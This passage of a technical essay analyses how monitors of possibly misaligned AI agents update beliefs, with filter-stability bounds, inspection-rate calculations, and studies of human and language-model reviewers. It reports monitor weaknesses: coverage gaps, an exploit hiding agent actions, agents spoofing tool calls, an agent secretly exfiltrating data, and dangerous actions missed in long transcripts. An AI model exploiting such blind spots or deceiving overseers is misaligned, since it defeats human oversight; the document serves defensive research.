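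Let t be the largest KL divergence between a row of the true transition table and the monitor's version of it, and let o be the same for the observation table. Let Z be the expected KL divergence of the monitor's belief from the belief of an ideal monitor with the right prior and tables. At the next step, Z becomes Z′, where

Z′ ≤ Z + e − aZ²

e = t + w log N + 3g√o

a = g² / (2 log²(N/w))

The term e is the error that each step can add, and aZ² is the correction that the observations guarantee. The two are equal at

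√(e/a) = (log(N/w)/g) √(2e)

When e is small, a monitor whose divergence starts below this level stays below it on average. A monitor that starts above this level gets arbitrarily close to it.

The proof follows the divergence D between the two beliefs through one step:

1. The transition adds at most t, by the same chain-rule argument as for a monitor with the right model.
2. Mixing in the uniform distribution adds at most w log N, because no belief has a larger divergence from the uniform distribution than log N.
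3. The observation adds at most o and, on average, subtracts the divergence d between the two monitors' forecasts of that observation. The same subtraction makes KL divergence fall under a right model.
4. If the beliefs are far apart, d cannot be small. Since the monitor gives every state a probability of at least w/N, a divergence of D requires the probabilities to differ by at least D/log(N/w) in total. Under the true table, the forecasts then differ by at least g times as much, and the errors in the monitor's own table can hide at most √(2o) of this. Pinsker's inequality, by which KL divergence is at least half the square of such a total difference, gives d ≥ ½(gD/log(N/w))² − 3g√o + o.
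5. Adding these up cancels o. Since the average of D² is at least the square of the average of D, the recursion for Z follows.

### How loose the bound is

Suppose the coin-toss monitor has the right model and mixes in the uniform distribution with w = 0.01. The only error is then the mixing itself, so e = 0.01 × log 2 = 0.0069, and the bound is

(log 200/0.15) × √0.0139 = 4.2 nats

A monitor that gives a probability of 1.6% to something the ideal monitor is certain of has a divergence of 4.2 nats. The mixing alone keeps the divergence below log 200 = 5.3 nats, so the theorem adds little.

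The actual error is less than a hundredth of the bound. During a long aligned spell, the effects of the evidence and the prediction balance when the ideal monitor's belief is about 1.0% and the modified monitor's is about 5.7%, a divergence of about 0.03 nats. The bound is loose partly because it uses Pinsker's inequality, which guarantees a divergence of only 0.045 nats between the two flag rates, while their actual divergence is 0.140 nats.

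The bound is useless for the careful agent. The error in the observation table is o = 0.055, and the value of observation falls from 0.15 to 0.03 because the true flag rates are only three percentage points apart. The bound therefore comes to about 42 nats, far above the 5.3 nats that the mixing ensures.

The theorem improves on the mixing limit only if e is below g²/2. If the monitor expects a rate of 20% from misaligned agents, their actual rate must be at least about 18.8% to meet this condition, even if t is zero and w is negligible. The theorem therefore shows that informative observations can keep errors from accumulating when the state hardly changes, but developers cannot use it to predict how large the errors will be.

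*Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) uses the same measure to show that the initial error decays exponentially, by a factor of 1 − g⁴ per step, when the monitor has the right model and starts from the uniform distribution. The 2007 techniques show only polynomial decay. With g = 0.15, however, the 2022 result guarantees an expected total variation distance of 0.05 only after about 5,900 steps, far more than the monitors in the coin-toss example need.

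Demirci, Kara and Yüksel (2025), in *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control*, also allow errors in both tables. They compare the distributions of beliefs that the right and wrong models produce after one step from the same starting belief. Without further assumptions, the distance between these distributions is at most twice the sum of the distances between the tables. They show by example that this linear dependence cannot be improved in general. Their long-run results need an extra condition that makes the filter contract. With the coin-toss classifier, their simplest sufficient condition holds only if the agent switches on more than 11.5% of steps.

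### Internal values that drift while the estimate stays good

A monitor's internal calculation can also be far from exact without doing much harm. Wen and colleagues proved this in September 2026 for an approximate filter that replaces the exact prediction with a simpler formula. With two states, it turns log-odds of x into

L tanh((1 − 2q)x/L)

where L = log((1 − q)/q) is the limit of the exact prediction. As switches become rarer, the largest gap between the exact and approximate log-odds grows without limit, at least in proportion to L. Yet at the very inputs that the proof uses to show this growth, the KL divergence between the resulting probabilities goes to zero.

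At x = L/2, for example, a switch rate of 0.001 gives log-odds of 3.42 from the exact formula and 3.19 from the approximate one, or probabilities of 96.8% and 96.0%. At a switch rate of one in a trillion, the log-odds are 13.8 and 12.8. The gap in log-odds grows from 0.24 to 1.05, but both probabilities now exceed 99.999%, and the divergence between them falls from 0.0009 nats to less than a millionth of a nat. Both formulas favour the same state, and the gap in log-odds hardly matters this close to certainty.

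A second theorem covers whole records. When both filters start from even odds and see the same observations, the expected divergence between their final beliefs goes to zero as switches become rarer. A developer therefore cannot conclude that a monitor estimates badly just because its internal values differ from the exact filter's.

The proofs assume a fixed number of states, equal switch rates and numerical observations with Gaussian noise. The second theorem also covers only records whose length grows like log(1/q), which is roughly how long a filter takes to become confident. With the coin-toss numbers, such a record would last 50 steps or a little more, while the agent stays in one state for 1,000 steps on average. Most of these records would therefore contain no switch, and the theorem does not establish that the approximate filter recovers after one.

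Wen and colleagues simulated longer records, of 8/q steps, at two switch rates. The approximate filter stayed within 0.007 nats of the exact one. A simpler filter, which shrinks its log-odds by a constant factor at each step but sets no limit on them, reached a divergence of 5.5 nats at a switch rate of 1 in 256. Its log-odds grow so large during a long spell between switches that they take on the order of 1/q steps to reverse after the next switch.

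They also trained neural networks to do the filtering on short records. A network built from two blocks of Mamba, a design that compresses the past into a fixed-size memory, met their accuracy criterion at four of six switch rates on short records but only two of six on long ones.

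## Allowing for a monitor whose belief decides how closely it looks

In the calculations so far, the monitor gets an observation at every step, whatever it believes. But careful reading costs money, so a company has reason to concentrate it on the agents it already suspects. OpenAI's layered system does something like this within a single stretch of activity, since each layer selects what the next one examines more closely. Recovery is at risk when the selection also depends on the agent's past record, because a trusted agent then gets less scrutiny and the monitor has fewer chances to discover that its trust was a mistake.

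People seem to relax their scrutiny in this way, at least in part. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people use its coding agent, Claude Code, which by default asks for approval before each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically about 20% of the time, and users with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they have changed how they supervise rather than stopped supervising. The figures don't show whether trust caused the change. Some users may have changed the default to suit their preferences, and those who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

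### Inspecting in proportion to suspicion

Suppose the monitor in the coin-toss example inspects a share of steps equal to its current probability of misalignment, p, and assumes that the agent never switches. It chooses the steps at random, and the agent cannot tell which ones. A skipped step carries no information, so the log-odds x stay where they are. If the agent is misaligned, an inspected step adds 0.140 on average, so the average growth per step is

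dx/dn = 0.140p, where p = eˣ/(1 + eˣ)

Here n counts all steps, inspected or not. Rearranging gives dn = (1 + e⁻ˣ)dx/0.140. Integrating from a starting value x₀ up to even odds, where x = 0, gives

n = (e^(−x₀) − x₀ − 1)/0.140

A monitor that starts with a suspicion of 1 in 10,000 (x₀ = −9.21) needs about 72,000 steps, compared with 66 if it inspects every step. It needs the same amount of evidence in both cases, but at first it inspects only one step in 10,000. About 90% of the delay passes before its suspicion reaches 1 in 1,000.

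| Starting probability of misaligned | Every step inspected | Share inspected equals suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 33 steps | 730 steps |
| 1 in 1,000 | 49 steps | 7,200 steps |
| 1 in 10,000 | 66 steps | 72,000 steps |
| 1 in a million | 99 steps | 7.2 million steps |

When a monitor's belief decides how closely it looks, recovery time grows in proportion to the prior odds, so a prior ten times as extreme takes about ten times as long to correct. Under full inspection, recovery time grows only with the logarithm of those odds.

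The equation treats inspections as a smooth flow, each providing the average amount of evidence. Real inspections are rare and random, which slows recovery further. Four in five inspections of a misaligned agent produce no flag, and each of these lowers the monitor's suspicion and so delays the next inspection. With this randomness included, half of all monitors that start with a belief of 1 in 10,000 need more than about 136,000 steps, and one in ten needs about a million.

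The average recovery time is infinite. An inspection of a misaligned agent divides the odds of alignment by 4 with probability 0.2 and multiplies them by 1.1875 with probability 0.8, so on average the odds don't change (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 1.1875 = 1). The wait for the next inspection is roughly proportional to these odds, so the average wait stays near 10,000 steps after any number of inspections. Most monitors recover within a few hundred inspections, but a shrinking minority have long runs of quiet inspections and then wait so long for the next one that the average wait stays high.

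Every monitor of this kind eventually recovers, because its suspicion never reaches zero. But a monitor may never recover if it stops looking altogether once its suspicion falls below some level. For example, a monitor that starts at even odds and stops inspecting below 1% will clear as many as one in 99 misaligned agents and never revisit those decisions.

### Trust that expires

A monitor that allows for switching escapes most of this delay. With q = 0.001 and no observations at all, its suspicion after n steps, starting from zero, is

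p = (1 − 0.998ⁿ)/2

This reaches 1% after about 10 steps and 10% after about 111. The monitor's trust therefore declines unless new inspections restore it. Because the share it inspects equals its suspicion, the monitor inspects more as its trust declines.

With both effects included, the average growth in suspicion while the agent is misaligned is approximately

dp/dn = q(1 − 2p) + 0.140p²(1 − p)

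The first term represents the expiry of trust, and the second represents the evidence from inspections. Starting from a belief of 1 in 10,000, the monitor now reaches even odds in about 140 steps instead of 72,000. With an assumed switch rate of only one in a million, it takes about 4,100 steps. For small switch rates q, the recovery time is roughly proportional to 1/√q, so a developer who considers a change of disposition very unlikely can still make recovery much faster by assigning it a small probability instead of zero.

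The drawback is that the monitor never stops inspecting an aligned agent. At q = 0.001, suspicion settles at about 10%, where expiring trust raises it as fast as reassuring evidence lowers it, so the monitor keeps reading about one step in ten. If the agent then turns misaligned, the monitor needs about 60 steps to reach even odds, compared with about 30 under full inspection, which would have held its suspicion near 1%. Reading a tenth of the steps may be worth twice the delay, so inspection that follows suspicion isn't harmful in itself, but it is harmful when combined with trust that never expires.

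### What a minimum inspection rate buys

A company can also set a minimum share of steps that the monitor inspects regardless of its belief. The figures below use the first differential equation again, for a monitor that assumes the agent never switches, but the share inspected is now either p or the minimum, whichever is higher.

| Minimum share inspected | Recovery from 1 in 10,000 | Recovery from 1 in a million |
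|---|---|---|
| None | 72,000 steps | 7.2 million steps |
| 0.1% | 24,000 steps | 57,000 steps |
| 1% | 4,000 steps | 7,300 steps |
| 10% | 570 steps | 900 steps |
| 100% | 66 steps | 99 steps |

The first 1% shortens the delay far more than any later 1%. It cuts the delay by a factor of 18 for the milder prior and almost 1,000 for the more extreme one, because recovery time again depends mainly on the logarithm of the prior odds. The average recovery time also becomes finite.

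A low minimum inspection rate still gives little protection against fast harm. If a misaligned agent needs 100 steps to do damage, a 1% rate leaves a 37% chance that the monitor inspects none of them. The minimum also works only if the agent cannot influence which steps the monitor sees or what they show. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that agents in the Hugging Face incident learned to spoof their tool calls, so the commands and outputs in the transcripts no longer matched what they had done. Inspecting more of those transcripts would not have supplied the missing evidence.

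### When suspicion removes the evidence

Early suspicion can also perpetuate itself. Suppose a company restricts agents it suspects, and an agent reveals its disposition only on steps where it can act freely. If the share of free steps is 1 − p, this case mirrors the one above. Each free step by an aligned agent lowers the log-odds of misalignment by 0.094 on average. A monitor that starts out 99% sure that such an agent is misaligned needs about 1,100 steps to return to even odds, compared with 49 if the agent were free throughout. A monitor that starts at 99.99% needs about 107,000 steps.

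Shutting down an aligned agent by mistake makes the error permanent, because the agent can no longer produce evidence that it is aligned. The company may not notice the mistake either. If it judges its monitors only by what happened to agents that kept running, it can discover misaligned agents it wrongly trusted but not aligned agents it wrongly stopped.

The company can keep collecting some evidence about a suspected agent by letting it work on tasks where it could misbehave without doing damage. Like any test, this fails if a misaligned agent recognises the arrangement and behaves well until the restrictions end.

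### When an observation is worth its price

Inspecting less can be the right decision. *When to observe a Markov chain* presents a textbook problem, adapted from work by Shuman and colleagues, in which an estimator tracks a changing state. At every step, the estimator decides whether to look, which reveals the current state exactly but incurs a fixed penalty. It then names the state it estimates to be most likely and incurs a separate penalty if it is wrong.

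The expected cost of looking is a straight-line function of the belief, while the cost of not looking is concave, bulging upwards between certainty in one state and certainty in another. The beliefs at which looking is worthwhile therefore form a convex set. With two states this set is a single interval, so the estimator looks when it is unsure and doesn't look when it is nearly certain either way.

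Suppose that the agent switches at q = 0.001, each wrong estimate costs 1 and each look costs 0.1. An estimator that considered only the current step would look once its suspicion reached 10%, or about every 111 steps. But a look also improves the estimates that follow it. If the estimator looks every k steps, its average cost per step is roughly

0.1/k + 0.001k/2

This is lowest at k = √(2 × 0.1/0.001), or about 14 steps, when suspicion is only about 1.4%. The total is then about a quarter of the total under the short-sighted rule.

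Since each look reveals the state, the best decision depends only on what the last look showed and how long ago it was. In effect, a monitor can rely on a clean inspection only for a limited time. Flags from an imperfect classifier don't reset the monitor's belief this way, so a monitor that relies on them must also consider the earlier record.

The solution is optimal only if the monitor's belief is correct. Suppose the agent never switches, the deployment lasts 500 steps, and the monitor puts the probability of misalignment at 1 in 10,000. By the monitor's estimate, one look at the start would save an average of 0.0001 × 500 = 0.05. This is less than the 0.1 penalty for looking, so the monitor never looks. If 1 agent in 100 is actually misaligned, the monitor loses an average of 5 per deployment to save 0.1. The rule gives it no reason to check whether its prior is correct.

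### Filter stability when actions depend on beliefs

Most stability theorems describe an observer who only watches. *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control* (2024) explains why they don't carry over directly to an observer who also acts. Such an observer may base its actions on everything it has seen, so what happens next can depend on the distant past as well as the current state.

McDonald and Yüksel prove a version that allows for actions, called controlled filter stability. Two observers see the same observations and actions, and both know the policy, the rule that selects actions from past observations. They differ only in their priors, one of which is mistaken. The actions can change how the hidden state moves, as restarting an agent might, but not how each state produces observations. If the mistaken prior doesn't rule out the true starting state, and single observations are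 informative enough to pass the one-step observability test, the observers' predictions of the next state converge under every policy.

The proof first uses the Blackwell–Dubins theorem on merging opinions to show that the observers' forecasts of the next observation converge, whatever the policy. It then uses the scoring that one-step observability provides to extend this agreement to the hidden state.

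The second step fails when observations are taken several at a time. The next three observations depend partly on the actions taken between them, which may depend on the whole earlier record. Two situations with the same current state can then lead to different observations, so no fixed score works for both. McDonald and Yüksel note that this problem disappears if the policy fixes its actions in advance for each stretch of observations. A monitor that needs pairs of steps to tell a cheating agent from a planning one would then have to choose its interventions for each pair before seeing it.

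The theorem doesn't cover a monitor whose belief determines whether it inspects a step, because that decision changes what it observes. A skipped step gives a blank observation regardless of the agent's state. If two monitors with different priors skip every step and the agent never switches state, each keeps its prior forever.

A minimum inspection rate appears to repair the proof, although this is an inference that the paper does not prove. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of a spot check, regardless of the monitor's belief. Then at every step and under every policy, the probability that a spot check produces a flag is 0.05% for an aligned agent and 0.2% for a misaligned one. The central lemma requires only one stream of observations with such fixed probabilities, so the monitor can add any number of inspections based on its belief. The spot checks must continue for the whole deployment,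 and the theorem gives no rate of convergence.

### The cost of acting on a wrong prior

A belief that recovers may still have done damage on the way. McDonald and Yüksel compare the expected cost of a policy designed for the wrong prior with that of the best policy for the right one. They divide the difference at any chosen step into three parts:

- the transient cost, from worse decisions before that step
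- the strategic measure cost, from the worse situation in which those decisions have left the system
- the filter approximation cost, from whatever error remains in the belief afterwards

Filter stability removes only the last of these. If a trusting monitor gives a misaligned agent the passwords to a server in the first week, the agent still has them after the monitor corrects its belief in the second week.

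One bound does not require stability. The extra long-run average cost is at most four times the total variation distance between the priors, multiplied by the largest possible cost of a step. If one agent in 100 is misaligned and the monitor assumes one in 10,000, the bound is about 4% of that largest cost. It is small because the mistake rarely matters, but 4% is still a lot if the largest cost is a catastrophe. For the informed and trusting monitors, whose priors differ by 0.49, the bound is uninformative because it exceeds the largest possible cost.

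If the filter is stable, the extra average cost of a wrong prior is at most the difference between the best achievable costs under the most and least favourable priors. If the best achievable cost is the same for every prior, a wrong prior does not raise the long-run average cost. This condition holds in the coin-toss example if the company can undo all its decisions and the agent keeps switching, because the starting state eventually stops mattering. The condition fails if an early mistake can cause irreversible harm.

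A long-run average also gives no weight to any loss that ends, so 72,000 steps of misplaced trust add nothing to it if the monitor recovers and the deployment goes on forever. Discounted losses, which give later steps less weight, are more realistic here. If each step counts 1% less than the one before, nearly half the total weight falls within the first 66 steps, before the monitor that starts at 1 in 10,000 recovers even under full inspection. For discounted losses, McDonald and Yüksel obtain a bound that doesn't depend on the priors, but it requires exponential stability under every policy and still includes the full loss from the early period.

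### How much agent activity developers inspect

Published figures cover only part of what these calculations require. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports OpenAI as saying that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic. A later outside examination by Rein and Kaufman found that 0.8% of internal Codex traffic was not covered, though the two figures may not describe the same traffic or period. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that the examination's estimate for agentic traffic in general was lower than 0.8% but could be too high or too low. The examiners also found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards.

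A pilot assessment by METR found that Anthropic's internal monitoring didn't cover traffic outside Claude Code and missed calls to subagents, the helper agents that an agent starts for parts of its task. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has since proposed that AI companies publicly measure three things, including the oversight of agents, and gives a snapshot of the company's own figures.

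Among Anthropic's customers, a human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of agents' tool calls. The share was 87% on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. These estimates come from Claude's own classification of individual calls, and the people counted as involved may have done much less than inspect the call.

An overall share can also hide the lowest share that any one agent receives, which matters most for recovery. If a monitor skips a random 6% of every agent's steps, recovery from a prior of 1 in 10,000 takes about 70 steps instead of 66. If the monitor reads everything from 94% of agents and nothing from the rest, the published share is the same, but the monitor never corrects a mistake about the agents it doesn't read. GovAI proposes that companies report the monitored share separately for each type of deployment, which would expose some of these gaps. To show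 whether trust reduces scrutiny, a company would also have to report how the share changes as an agent builds up a clean record.

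## How people revise judgments about a hidden state

Even when software monitors an agent, a person often interprets the alerts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. People don't apply Bayes' rule exactly in their heads, and psychologists have measured how far they depart from it, using tasks in which the experimenter knows the hidden state and can calculate the correct belief after every observation.

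### Detecting a change of urn

Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, ran three such experiments at the University of Chicago. A computer drew balls from an urn of mostly red balls. Before each draw, it could switch permanently to an urn of mostly blue balls, with a fixed probability of 2% to 20%. A blue ball was 1.5, 3 or 9 times as likely to come from the blue urn as from the red one. The switch probability and this ratio stayed on the screen, so participants had all the information they needed to calculate the right answer.

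In the first experiment, 40 people watched 18 sequences of ten balls and estimated the probability of a switch after every ball. They earned $11.62 on average, while the exact filter would have earned $14.23. Massey and Wu judged each revision separately by using the participant's previous estimate as the prior and calculating how much the new ball should have changed it. When signals were clearest and switches most common, the median correct response to a blue ball was a rise of 23 percentage points, but participants raised their estimates by 12. When signals were noisiest and switches rarest, the correct rise was 5.6 points, but participants raised their estimates by 2.2. The shortfall was much larger in points in the first case but slightly larger in proportion in the second, so these medians alone don't show where people react worst.

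The second experiment, with 32 undergraduates, gives a cleaner comparison because Massey and Wu matched the sequences so that the correct final answers were almost the same. For example, three red balls followed by three blue ones imply a 41% probability of a switch if the signals are noisy and switches are rare. The sequence red, red, blue, red, blue, red implies the same probability if the signals are clearer and switches are more common. Participants tended to overestimate the probability in the noisy, stable case and underestimate it in the clear, unstable one. 29 of the 32 showed this pattern in most comparisons.

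In the third experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball and changed their predictions 42% more often than a perfect forecaster would have. When signals were clearest and switches most common, the correct probability that a switch had happened had reached 0.90, on average, before the students first predicted blue. When signals were noisiest and switches rarest, it had reached only 0.11.

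People should predict blue once the blue urn becomes more likely than the other, but comparing both averages with 0.5 overstates the bias. With the clearest signals, a single blue ball raises the probability from near zero to about 0.7, so even a perfect forecaster's average would be well above 0.5. With the noisiest signals, even six blue balls in a row from the start would not justify predicting blue, so any stray guess of blue looks like an overreaction.

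Massey and Wu explain this as "system neglect". People respond mainly to the signals they see and too little to the system that produces them, which includes how reliable the signals are and how often the state changes. They therefore revise their beliefs by similar amounts in different systems, too little when Bayes' rule requires a large revision and too much when it requires a small one. The idea comes from earlier work by Griffin and Tversky on coins that land on one side 70% of the time. People find four heads in five tosses more convincing than 32 heads in 60, although the odds that the coin favours heads are about 13 to 1 in the first case and 30 to 1 in the second.

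Wang, Wu and Wu (2026), in *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, repeated the urn task with 30 people while scanning their brains and found the same pattern. They also estimated the numbers implied by participants' behavior.

| Quantity | Actual value | Value that fits participants' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Switch probability | 1% | 3.7% |
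| Switch probability | 5% | 5.2% |
| Switch probability | 10% | 6.5% |
| Likelihood ratio of a blue ball | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Likelihood ratio of a blue ball | 3 | 2.3 |
| Likelihood ratio of a blue ball | 9 | 3.5 |

The bias also appears outside urn experiments. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found overreaction to weak signals and underreaction to strong ones in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets.

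### What this implies for a reviewer of flags

Watching an agent that is rarely misaligned resembles the case with noisy signals and rare switches. In the coin-toss example, the switch rate is 0.001 and each step provides about 0.09 to 0.14 nats of evidence on average, not much more than the 0.08 nats from a ball in the noisiest urns. If reviewers behave like the participants, they will overreact to single flags.

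If a reviewer treats the switch rate of 0.001 as 0.01, one flag after a long quiet spell raises their estimate of the probability that the agent is misaligned to 20%, compared with 2.5% for the exact filter. A second flag in a row raises the reviewer's estimate above 50%, while the filter's estimate passes 50% only after four. An aligned agent draws two flags in a row about once every 420 steps, so the reviewer would raise many false alarms. The same error would help when the reviewer wrongly trusts a misaligned agent, because their estimate would correct sooner than the filter's.

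With clear evidence, reviewers would make the opposite error and update too little. Suppose an alarm is nine times as probable from a misaligned agent as from an aligned one, and a reviewer starts with a 1 in 10,000 probability that the agent is misaligned and assumes that its state doesn't change. Five alarms in a row should raise that probability above 50%. A reviewer who treats the ratio of 9 as 3.5, as Wang and colleagues' participants did, would need eight.

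Both calculations extrapolate beyond the experiments, in which the lowest switch probability was 1%. That is ten times the rate in the coin-toss example, and real rates of misalignment may be even lower.

### How closely people follow the two-state filter

Participants in the urn task knew the switch rate, but a reviewer has to learn it. Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, tested whether people can learn it and compared their choices with the same two-state filter that the coin-toss monitor uses. In their main task, 48 people saw a star on a screen and judged which of two triangles had produced it. The source switched between trials at a rate that participants were not told. The rate stayed constant within a block but varied between blocks from 0.05 to 0.95.

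The filter described people's choices well once Glaze and colleagues let the assumed switch rate vary from block to block. This version fitted better than one with a single rate throughout for 43 of the 48 people, so they did adapt. It also fitted better for 34 people than a simpler rule that lets old evidence fade at a constant rate, and for 34 than a rule that adds up all evidence to a fixed limit. The advantage over the rule with a limit was small, and Glaze and colleagues acknowledge that they could barely distinguish the two with their task. The difference hardly matters for recovery, because both the filter and the rule with a limit stop confidence from growing indefinitely.

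People were much worse at learning the switch rate than at using it. When the true rate rose by 0.10, the rate implied by a typical participant's choices rose by only 0.04. Participants overestimated low rates and underestimated high ones, as in the urn experiments. More practice did not help, since the increase was no larger over the last 200 trials of each block. In blocks that began with feedback on every trial, the increase was 0.056.

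A second task shows that an old judgment can persist briefly. Thirteen people watched moving dots and reported the final direction of motion. The direction reversed about once every ten seconds in the slow condition and twice a second in the fast one. People behaved as if the slow rate were about once every three seconds. Yet in the slow condition, they were right only 7% of the time when the motion was faint and the last reversal came less than 300 milliseconds before the end, while the filter fitted to their own choices predicted 35%. With longer to watch, they were right 84% of the time, so they held on to the old direction longer than the filter predicted but did recover.

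People may find it harder to reverse a judgment about an environment when they interact with it. In *Interacting with volatile environments stabilizes hidden-state inference and its brain signatures*, participants behaved as if the hidden state's switch rate were 0.115 when they interacted with the environment and 0.191 in the comparison condition. They also needed more conflicting evidence to change their minds when they were interacting. This suggests that a supervisor who steers an agent may give up a first impression more slowly than one who reads its logs afterwards.

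These urn tasks leave out much of what makes monitoring hard. Participants see one signal at a time, can read it quickly, and have nothing else to do. The signals aren't chosen to mislead them, and they learn the answer after ten draws. A supervisor has to decide where to look and may have already read hundreds of uneventful logs that week.

### First impressions of an AI system

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied 240 people's beliefs about a scripted AI assistant. Participants worked with it on three tasks, with ten trials each. The assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about images. After each trial, participants saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the assistant was to get the next one right.

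They revised these estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required (a slope of 0.52, with a standard error of 0.06). If a reviewer gave every observation in the coin-toss example half its proper weight, recovery from a prior of 1 in 10,000 would take about 132 steps instead of 66.

Participants also carried their impressions from one task to the next. When a participant's last estimate in one task was ten points higher, their first estimate in the next was about three points higher. Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over as irrational, which seems too strict, because a system's skills at different tasks may well be related. But once the analysis included participants' impressions, the assistant's actual accuracy in the previous task did not help predict their first estimate in the next, so a mistaken impression would carry over just as a correct one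 would.

Those participants learned the truth after every trial. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied whether people received this feedback. Students answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. The model argued for the right answer on the first four questions with some students, and for the wrong answer every time with others. On the fifth question, it always disagreed with the student.

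| Experiment | Feedback after each question | Persuaded by the assistant that had been right | Persuaded by the assistant that had been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (123 students) | yes | 95% | 61% |
| Second (128 students) | no | 90% | 89% |
| Third, conversations only | yes | 67% | 21% |
| Third, conversations only | no | 38% | 48% |

The third experiment, with 420 students, assigned feedback at random and ended with a question that the student had answered correctly and with high confidence. The difference between 38% and 48% is not statistically significant. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not make people less willing to follow the assistant. Trust started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors, whereas Jones and colleagues had expected it to build with a good record.

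The students also had trouble telling honest error from deliberate deception, the distinction that matters most to a monitor of misalignment. Even those who had received feedback and knew that the assistant was usually wrong rated the two almost equally as explanations, with error at 5.7 and deception at 5.9 on a seven-point scale, although the experimenters had instructed the model to mislead them.

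### Supervising agents at work

A supervisor can also fail to revise a judgment because they never notice the evidence. In *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026), developers wrote software with an agent that was secretly sabotaging the project. According to RDEL's *How well can developers detect sabotage from an AI coding agent?*, a newsletter summary of the study, 107 developers spent five hours building a shopping app while the agent tried to send synthetic personal data to an outside address. Although 86% of them reported security-related backgrounds, 94% failed to catch the sabotage.

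In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) examined how such lapses happen by giving 36 people six programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect that passed the automatic checks. The instructions had warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. Among those who failed to fix a defect, some ran only generic checks and some misread evidence of it. In the filter's terms, the first group made observations that could not distinguish good code from bad, and the second gave a useful observation the wrong likelihood. Developers' habits encourage the first mistake. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

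Participants paid closer attention after a visible failure, but apparently not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task in which the agent's code had openly failed the checks, but only 1 of 11 when one faultless task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain, though the drop remained significant after an adjustment for task difficulty. If it holds up, one faultless task can undo most of the effect of a visible failure. For the coin-toss monitor, by comparison, offsetting one flag takes about eight quiet steps.

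People may also be less willing to challenge a mistake when they believe an AI made it. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade when they believed it came from an AI system.

Supervisors' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have missed a defect. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues failed to fix 43 silent defects, and for 34 of them they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.1 for the defects they fixed and 3.5 for those they missed. A better display may raise confidence without improving judgment. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed an interface for checking the work of computer-use agents. Participants found errors faster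 with it and felt surer of their decisions, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

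## How language-model monitors behave on long transcripts

Language models can read far more than a human reviewer, but they don't apply Bayes' rule exactly either. They make two errors that are easy to confuse because both leave a wrong verdict in place after contrary evidence arrives. A monitor may miss the new evidence, or it may register the evidence but adjust its log-odds too little. Better reading helps only with the first error. Most experiments on monitors measure missed evidence, while most experiments on updating too little use other tasks, such as grading texts or diagnosing patients.

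### Where a monitor keeps its early judgments

In the simplest design, the model reads the whole transcript and gives one verdict. If the company wants a new verdict a day later, the model rereads the whole transcript, including the new part. Nothing carries over between readings unless someone puts the earlier verdict in the prompt. A fresh reading can therefore correct an early mistake if the model finds the relevant evidence in the long transcript.

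Language models may be better suited to judging a record all at once than to updating step by step. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) describes a model trained to follow Bayes' rule and tests it by restricting which parts of the input it could use at each point. Restrictions that forced it to update step by step reduced its accuracy by 28%, while restrictions that suited a single calculation over all the data reduced it by 16%. Because both kinds of restriction reduced accuracy, these results are only indirect evidence about how the model normally works.

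A second design splits the transcript into pieces. After each piece, the model writes a summary, and its next call receives only that summary and the next piece. Later calls can't recover any fact the summary leaves out, and an early verdict in the summary may influence how the model reads everything that follows. The monitor that kept writing "low risk" in the coin-toss example had both problems.

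The monitor can also keep an explicit score or belief and update it by a fixed rule, which determines how long an early judgment lasts. An unlimited sum of log-likelihood ratios can take thousands of steps to reverse, as it did for the monitor that assumed no switching. A score that decays quickly drops early mistakes sooner, but it also loses old evidence.

### Dangerous actions missed in long transcripts

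*Classifier Context Rot* (Martin and Roger, 2026) tested monitors that read the whole transcript. Transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, but earlier benchmarks for monitors rarely went beyond 100,000. Martin and Roger placed 800,000 tokens of harmless coding work before transcripts in which an agent does something subtly dangerous. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed the dangerous action 2 to 30 times as often as they did with the original transcripts alone.

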